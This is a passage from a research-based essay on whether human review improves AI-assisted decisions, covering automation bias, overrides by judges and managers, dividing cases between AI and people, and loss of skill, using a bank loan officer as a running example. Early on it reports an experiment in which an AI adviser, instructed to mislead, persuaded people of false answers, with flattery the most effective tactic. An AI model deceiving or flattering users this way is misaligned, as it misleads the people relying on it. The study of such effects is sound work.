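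When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the adviser's record made no difference in this case. Trust started high rather than building gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Even with feedback, participants were bad at working out why an adviser kept failing. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

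A first answer can also act as an anchor, so that people adjust it too little even when they can see that it is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the existing mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the existing mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

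When the recommended mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were 1.38 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the recommended mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the recommended mark, whoever they thought had given it. Nearly half of the original three-point error remained even when teachers thought the mark came from a colleague, so the AI label made an existing weakness worse. No teachers in the experiment marked the work from scratch, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the anchor.

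Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after marking the work, and on average they rated the human grader as more able in both situations. The differences between groups of teachers are more striking, though also uncertain. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, and no clear effect on those who were older, had only a first degree or were less confident with technology.

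Good writing makes errors harder to notice, because people often take fluency as a sign of accuracy, and an AI model can argue well for almost anything. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI changed participants' minds in 82% of the final conversations when it argued for a false answer and in 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. Their later experiments found that a conversation with the AI was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A loan officer who judges the agent's memo by how well it reads may miss a misread figure, because the memo can be just as clear with the wrong figure as with the right one.

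### Why people also reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people can trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a person, with money at stake. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, an effect they called "algorithm appreciation".

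The same people can be too sceptical of an AI's advice when it cites no source and too trusting when it does. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 doctors and examines cases in which a doctor's unaided answer differed from the AI's. When the AI cited no supporting source, doctors who had been wrong accepted its correct answer only 34% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its wrong answer 92% of the time. When it cited one, they accepted correct answers 77% of the time but resisted wrong ones only 35% of the time. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) also found that doctors are unlikely to accept an AI's conclusion in a high-risk case if they cannot see the basis for it.

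The experiments on aversion and automation bias also put people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the model's errors and then asked whether they wanted to rely on it at all. Shaw and Nave's first participants saw a specific answer to the puzzle in front of them and never learned whether it was right. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that such feedback matters a great deal, since people who received it stopped trusting the adviser indiscriminately and came closer to judging it on its record. In later work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Giving an officer the right to amend the agent's decisions may therefore make her more comfortable with them, whether or not she corrects any.

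Familiarity with AI also affects how much people rely on it, but the relationship is not linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The Greek teachers who felt confident with technology may belong in the middle group, since people learn little about how a chatbot fails by using it to plan lessons. On this evidence, a bank would be unwise to assume that the staff who are keenest to use AI will also be the best at reviewing its output.

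### What helps, and by how much

A simple remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. The task was easy, but the AI helping them repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Students who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into later decisions they made alone. But in the last experiment, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people with no AI.

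Users also have to notice a warning among everything else on the screen. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking its results. Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek experiment, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, and to practise pushing back. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea. The effect was large among the Pakistani doctors despite their 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group to show whether it would have been larger without the training.

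A more specific warning may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and again planted serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The gain was about half as large as the drop caused by flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Because the traffic light relies on other AI models to detect errors, it will stay green when they all make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two leading AI models overlapped more with each other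 than with people's errors.

Showing reviewers an AI's reasons does not always lead to better decisions than showing them its verdict alone, even though reasoning is easier to check. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 new ideas. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it favoured rejection, and both groups with AI made better decisions than those who worked alone. Adding written reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions further, and evaluators who read them may have rejected more of the unusual ideas with high potential.

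The readiness to follow negative advice resembles the teachers' acceptance of harsh marks, but it is not a general rule. Vicente and Matute compared an AI that wrongly reported disease with one that wrongly ruled it out, and found no significant difference in how readily people followed each one.

Whether an explanation helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. Among the 46 doctors, acceptance of correct advice was 43 percentage points higher with a supporting citation, and resistance to wrong advice was 57 points lower. If the citations caused these differences, they would improve the doctors' decisions only where the AI was right in more than about 57% of such disagreements. But the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, and they may have been more generous when they already believed the advice. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues,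 cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), provides clearer evidence. Systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Another remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. A loan officer who has already written down her answer can compare it with the agent's. But everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, and many changed their minds anyway. In the first experiment, the early conversations covered the questions students felt surest about, with an average confidence of 91%. When the unreliable AI disputed a correct answer in the first conversation, 56% of students gave it up. By the fourth conversation, after repeated feedback, 35% still did. Recording an answer first was clearly not enough to protect students, though greater confidence helped somewhat, and they might have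 done even worse if they had seen the AI's advice first.

Showing people several possible answers did not help much either. Shi and colleagues showed people three of the AI's candidate answers in random order, without revealing which was its top choice. In two tests, when the top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of the people who chose one of the three picked the right one. These questions were hard, and people working alone often failed them too.

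Shaw and Nave had more success getting people to reject wrong answers by offering money and feedback. In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, though they still accepted more than half. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

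| Puzzles solved | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI answer right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI answer wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The scores in the table are less encouraging than the rejection rates. Reward and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, including those they solved without AI. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered scores by about 12 points in the unrewarded group and about 19 in the rewarded group. The unaided scores come from a single puzzle per person, so the difference between these drops may not be real, but there is no sign that reward and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. The experiment gave the reward and the feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects.

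A bank can pay its loan officers for accuracy, but it cannot tell them the same day whether they were right. An officer will eventually learn from defaults to doubt some of the agent's approvals, but she gets no such feedback on refusals. To find the agent's mistaken refusals, the bank would have to lend to a few of the applicants the agent recommends rejecting and wait to see who repays.

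## Does human review make the decisions better?

A loan officer who reviews an AI agent's decisions corrects some of its mistakes, but she also overturns some decisions that were right. The accuracy of the two together is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

where *a* is the share of decisions the agent gets right alone, *f* is the share of those right decisions that she wrongly overrides, and *c* is the share of its mistakes that she corrects. Review improves accuracy only if the mistakes she removes, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the mistakes she adds, *af*.

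Suppose she corrects 30% of the agent's mistakes and overrides 2% of its correct decisions. With these invented figures, 1,000 applications would turn out as follows.

| Agent's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right decisions she overturns | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 91.2% |
| 99% | 3 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | 97.3% |

The officer is equally skilled in both rows, but the better agent gives her fewer mistakes to catch and more right decisions that she might wrongly override. To improve on the 99% agent, she would have to override fewer than about 0.3% of its right decisions. If the only choice is to approve or refuse, review helps when more than half of her overrides are right. In the first row, 30 of her 48 overrides are right, and in the second, about 3 of 23 are.

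Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a bank more than others. In the bakery example, a default cost £40,000 and a sound loan earned £8,000. If the officer overrode the 99% agent only to refuse loans, she would save £120,000 by stopping three bad loans and lose about £160,000 by stopping twenty good ones. If she stopped the same three bad loans but only ten good ones, the bank would be £40,000 better off, even though its decisions would be less accurate.

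The formula can also mislead if *c* stays fixed while *a* rises, because people may check a better system less carefully. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in a 2022 study of 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes how he gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application and learned where the AI was weak. If nobody had overridden a correct recommendation, recruiters with the 75% AI would have needed to correct more than 40% of its mistakes to beat colleagues who accepted everything the 85% AI recommended.

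Dell'Acqua's result supports the model of Athey and colleagues, in which an employer may prefer a weaker AI to keep its staff attentive. A larger experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), gives employers less reason to do so. Members of the American public judged whether statements were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. They were still right more often when they saw the AI's estimates (72.3%) than when they did not (68.9%), so the information improved accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it.

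### People and AI together

Human review improves decisions if people working with AI do better than the AI would alone. Researchers often report a different result, that people do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are largely about review.

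The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read the research and included 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. The better of the two is also a demanding standard, since an employer would have to know in advance which will do better. But the pattern is the same as before, in an almost entirely different set of studies.

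The results depend heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. According to the formula, the people looking at birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and those reading reviews must have wrongly overridden at least 5% of its right answers.

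Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, review becomes less useful as AI overtakes the reviewers, which has already happened in some professional work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues on diagnostic reasoning, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The paper calls the difference between the two groups of doctors statistically insignificant. One exception is *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), in which Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues found that collaboration improved the performance of both the experts and the AI.

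### Why a second opinion can make radiologists worse

Someone who uses information correctly cannot do worse on average by seeing an AI's estimate, since they could always ignore it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals use such estimates correctly. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

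Radiologists who saw an AI's estimates moved their own assessments towards them but were no more accurate on average. The estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while they gave their own nearly full weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image raises the odds of disease from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 80%. A radiologist who counts this as fresh evidence multiplies the odds again and arrives at 16 to 1, or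 94%, without any new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the same error mathematically. In its model, the overlap between the person's information and the AI's helps determine whether combining the two does good or harm. A loan officer could make this error too, because she and the agent read the same accounts.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to follow reviewers over a longer period. It studied radiologists working with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16% and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have begun to check it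 less. Mortality can't be used to tell which happened, because few deaths are likely to result from a disagreement over one scan.

### When judges and managers overrule

American bail decisions offer a clearer test of overrides, because the law specifies what judges must predict. A judge should release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who fail to appear in court or commit new crimes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm and concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. They did not examine whether judges who have an algorithm's advice improve on it.

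In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge may override the algorithm out of a preference for releasing more people, which is not a prediction error, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared those defendants with the 80% the algorithm rated lowest-risk. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but cases reach judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges, who had released similar people.

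Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so Angelova and colleagues infer that they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release before trial.

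Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, testing lengthened the average stay of new employees by about 15%. But managers who more often chose a yellow or red applicant over a green one hired people who left sooner, and there was no sign that these employees were more productive while they stayed. The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had turned her down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem but could not eliminate it.

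Neither study involves current AI. A modern system may leave reviewers less to add, or may make different mistakes. The two studies are still the best evidence here on overrides in real jobs, and they support giving most reviewers less freedom to overrule. Discretion also makes decisions inconsistent. In the pulmonary embolism data, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported and others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on who was on duty. Discretion can let in prejudice too. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money for bail from Black defendants than from white ones, though such a gap can have causes other than bias. An algorithm can learn the same prejudice from past decisions, but its owner can test it on thousands of cases and correct it once for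 everybody.

Reviewers also respond to how a decision will look. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which some judges received an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure altered the judges' decisions without making them more accurate.

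A bank could respond by letting only its best officers overrule the agent. It would need records of how their overrides turned out, because good reviewers are hard to identify in any other way. The successful judges were similar to the rest in experience, demographics and political affiliation. The one notable difference was that fewer had worked in law enforcement.

### What accuracy cannot settle

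Some reasons for keeping a reviewer are about accuracy. The officer may know something that is not in the file, such as that a supermarket is about to open opposite the bakery's new shop. The evidence on clinical histories and the best judges shows that such information can improve decisions. She may also recognise an unusual case for which the agent's past examples are a poor guide, such as a type of business the bank has never lent to. A bank can test both claims by recording why officers override the agent and checking the results, although it may have to wait years for enough unusual cases.

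People also defend discretion because they disagree about what a good decision is. Counting mistakes can't settle this disagreement, because *a*, *f* and *c* all depend on somebody having already defined the right answer. Suppose the agent approves the bakery's loan based on the bank's figures, and the officer refuses it because the owner has pledged the family home. The officer believes she corrected a mistake, but the bank's standard would count her refusal as wrongly overriding a sound decision.

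The same difficulty affects measures that look purely technical. The X-ray study inferred from radiologists' recommendations that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. A colleague who thought it only a tenth as bad would order more follow-up tests and, by the median radiologist's standard, make more mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues judged managers mainly by how long their hires stayed. That is reasonable where half the workers leave within about three months, but a manager might have wanted to give someone with a poor record a chance. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues insist that anyone comparing people with algorithms specify which outcomes count.

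Disagreement about values is a good reason for people to decide how much each outcome matters, but a weaker reason for each reviewer to decide it again in every case. If one officer takes the family home into account and her colleague does not, the baker's chances depend on which of them reviews the application. The bank could instead decide how much the home matters and apply that to everyone. Its rule will omit some considerations, however, and an officer who can refuse a loan for an unlisted reason may be the first to notice them. A bank that wants both consistency and this kind of correction could have her send such cases to whoever writes the rule.

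Human review can also matter for legitimacy, apart from accuracy. An applicant may feel entitled to explain herself to someone who can understand her and change the outcome, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Some laws require a human reviewer regardless of the effect on accuracy. A bank cannot refute the applicant's claim to a hearing by showing that review lowers accuracy, though it can show how much accuracy is lost. But this claim justifies review only by someone with real authority. An officer who signs eighty files a day without reading them does not give applicants a hearing, and may still overturn a few correct decisions.

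### Dividing the cases

A bank can let the agent decide the applications it is likely to get right and send only the others to a person. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 applications and gets 99% of them right. Its confidence is high on 9,000, of which 20 are wrong, and low on the other 1,000, of which 80 are wrong. The officer again corrects 30% of mistakes and wrongly overrides 2% of right decisions. If she reviews everything, she removes 30 mistakes and adds 198. If she reviews only the low-confidence cases, she removes 24 and adds about 18, so accuracy rises slightly above 99%. She would probably also do better on each file, since she has a tenth as many to read.

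Agarwal and colleagues tested such a division in their fact-checking experiment. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50%, people who saw it were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added information. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers therefore let the AI decide whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. It was almost as high (74.7%) when people handled their share without seeing the AI's estimates, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from the AI's advice to people.

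An August 2026 version of the paper calculates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could also search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Cases divided between them | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people review every case was slightly more accurate than using the older model alone but less accurate than using the newer one alone, as the formula predicts. With the newer model, dividing the cases was barely better than full automation. These results are predicted from how participants behaved in 2024, not measured in a new experiment, and they assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates in the same way. The participants were not experts, so trained fact-checkers might have kept a larger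 role. The accuracy figures are also rough. When the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

For radiologists, too, the best arrangement gave most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. It could reduce serious mistakes and save about half of the $10 cost per reading, compared with having radiologists read everything unaided. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) analyses part of the same data with a different method. Choosing between the AI, a radiologist and the two together improved on the best single arrangement when radiologists' time was free or cheap. Once their time became expensive enough, the method gave every case to the AI. The wider evidence also supports dividing the work, but it is weaker. In the 2026 analysis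 by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

A division like this works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. About 90% of the applicants to whom it gives a 90% chance of repayment should repay. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's estimates to meet this standard because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. The bank must also know how accurate its officers are on the cases it would send them. Referring a case because the agent is unsure helps only if the officer would do better. Decisions the agent is confident about may still be worth checking if the officer has information it lacks.

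The greatest danger is a mistake the agent makes confidently. In the example with 10,000 applications, no officer sees the 20 mistakes among the cases the agent is sure about. If a recession or a new kind of fraud makes the agent's confidence misleading, that number could grow without any more files reaching an officer. The bank can guard against this by sending an officer a random sample of the confident decisions, as long as it uses the sample to find faults in the agent and does not let her overturn a decision on a slight doubt. It must also keep checking the agent's estimates against whether borrowers repay. For a three-year loan, that may take three years, and by then the bank may have replaced the agent several times.

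## Does judgement weaken when it is not exercised?

A bank might have an AI agent handle most loan applications and send its loan officer only the hardest tenth, where the agent's confidence is low. She learned to judge hard applications by working on the easier ones, reading ordinary accounts and finding out years later which businesses had repaid. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same arrangement in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers automated whatever they could work out how to automate, and left the operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong.

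Bainbridge pointed out that operators who take over need more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the plant and it will need unusual handling. But they have spent months watching instead of practising. Their manual skills have deteriorated, so they may make the process oscillate when they try to steady it, and then struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their own handling. Their knowledge fades too, since people recall easily only what they use often. Lessons are a poor substitute for practice, because people acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

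In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. The automated plants of the time also relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she saw no reason to expect the next generation of operators to have the same skills.

Her point about lack of time applies less well to a bank. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. A loan officer can spend an afternoon on a difficult file, but may no longer know what to look for.

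### A skill that depends on practice

A small model with invented figures illustrates how an officer could lose her skill without the bank noticing. Let her skill be 1 when she handles every case herself. In each period she loses 10% of it, and practice restores up to 0.1, depending on how many cases she handles unaided:

*next skill* = 0.9 × *current skill* + 0.1 × *share of cases handled unaided*.

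If she handles every case, practice offsets the loss of skill. If an agent takes over four fifths of the cases, her skill falls to about 0.43 after twelve periods and eventually settles at 0.2. The same equation applies to a newcomer who starts with no skill.

| Periods | Experienced officer, a fifth of cases unaided | Newcomer, all cases unaided | Newcomer, a fifth of cases unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
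| 3 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

After twelve periods, the experienced officer still has three times the skill of a newcomer doing the same job with the same agent, because she practised for years before the agent arrived.

This would barely show in the bank's results. Suppose she reviews an agent that is right 99% of the time, and the share of its mistakes she catches falls in proportion to her skill, from 30% to 13%. Out of 1,000 applications, she now corrects about one mistake instead of three. If she wrongly overturns as many sound decisions as before, accuracy after review falls from 97.3% to 97.1%. The bank would have to test her without the agent to find out that she has lost more than half her skill.

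The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every case as equally instructive and assumes that she learns nothing from reviewing the agent's work. A few hard cases may teach her more than many easy ones.

Someone who does poor work without help may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but be making less effort because she is used to having help. A bank needs to know which is true of an officer, because one who has lost the skill needs practice, one who never learned it needs training, and one who is making less effort may recover as soon as the bank switches the AI agent off.

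### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is convenient for studying loss of skill because doctors record the same simple result every time. They examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

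*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

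The researchers could randomise which days had AI, but not whether an examination took place before or after AI arrived. The centres' patients also changed in between. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

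The results with the AI switched on also make deskilling a less certain explanation. In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had got worse. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with or without AI.

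The fall was also surprisingly quick for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. In answering another objection to their study, the researchers argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, the doctors were probably just as skilled as before but paying less attention, and the researchers do suggest that relying on AI had made the doctors less motivated and less focused. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

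A Norwegian trial helps separate skill from attention because it tested doctors after taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

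| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The trial was small and could have missed a modest loss, but its results make it unlikely that the experienced doctors had a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may occur only while doctors still use AI for some patients, and wear off once they stop.

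A Japanese study casts doubt on even a temporary loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. Doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland, and their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving in their unaided colonoscopies. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill caused by using AI. The study was also not randomised, and in *Reply to Henry and East* the researchers acknowledge that patients in the two kinds of room may have differed in unmeasured ways.

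*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding. That seems right, and taken together, the three studies make a weak case that experienced doctors lose skill. But all these doctors still did the whole examination by hand, while the AI only drew boxes on the screen. An AI lending agent that collects the documents, reads the accounts and writes the memo takes away much more of a loan officer's practice, and the colonoscopy studies cannot show how that affects her judgement.

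### Learners who skip the practice

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned some of them to use AI and then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), secondary-school students practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students who practised without it, but their grades in a later exam without AI were 17% lower.

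In an experiment at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with access to AI did worse on average in a quiz afterwards. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or repair their code scored far lower. This second comparison is less reliable than the main result because participants chose how to use the AI, and keener learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

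The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a stage in which they could ask it for help. When help was cheaper, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

AI seems to help some learners and hold back others. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers (Autor and colleagues, 2026; also described by Yao), AI improved the quality of drafts. When everyone later worked without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

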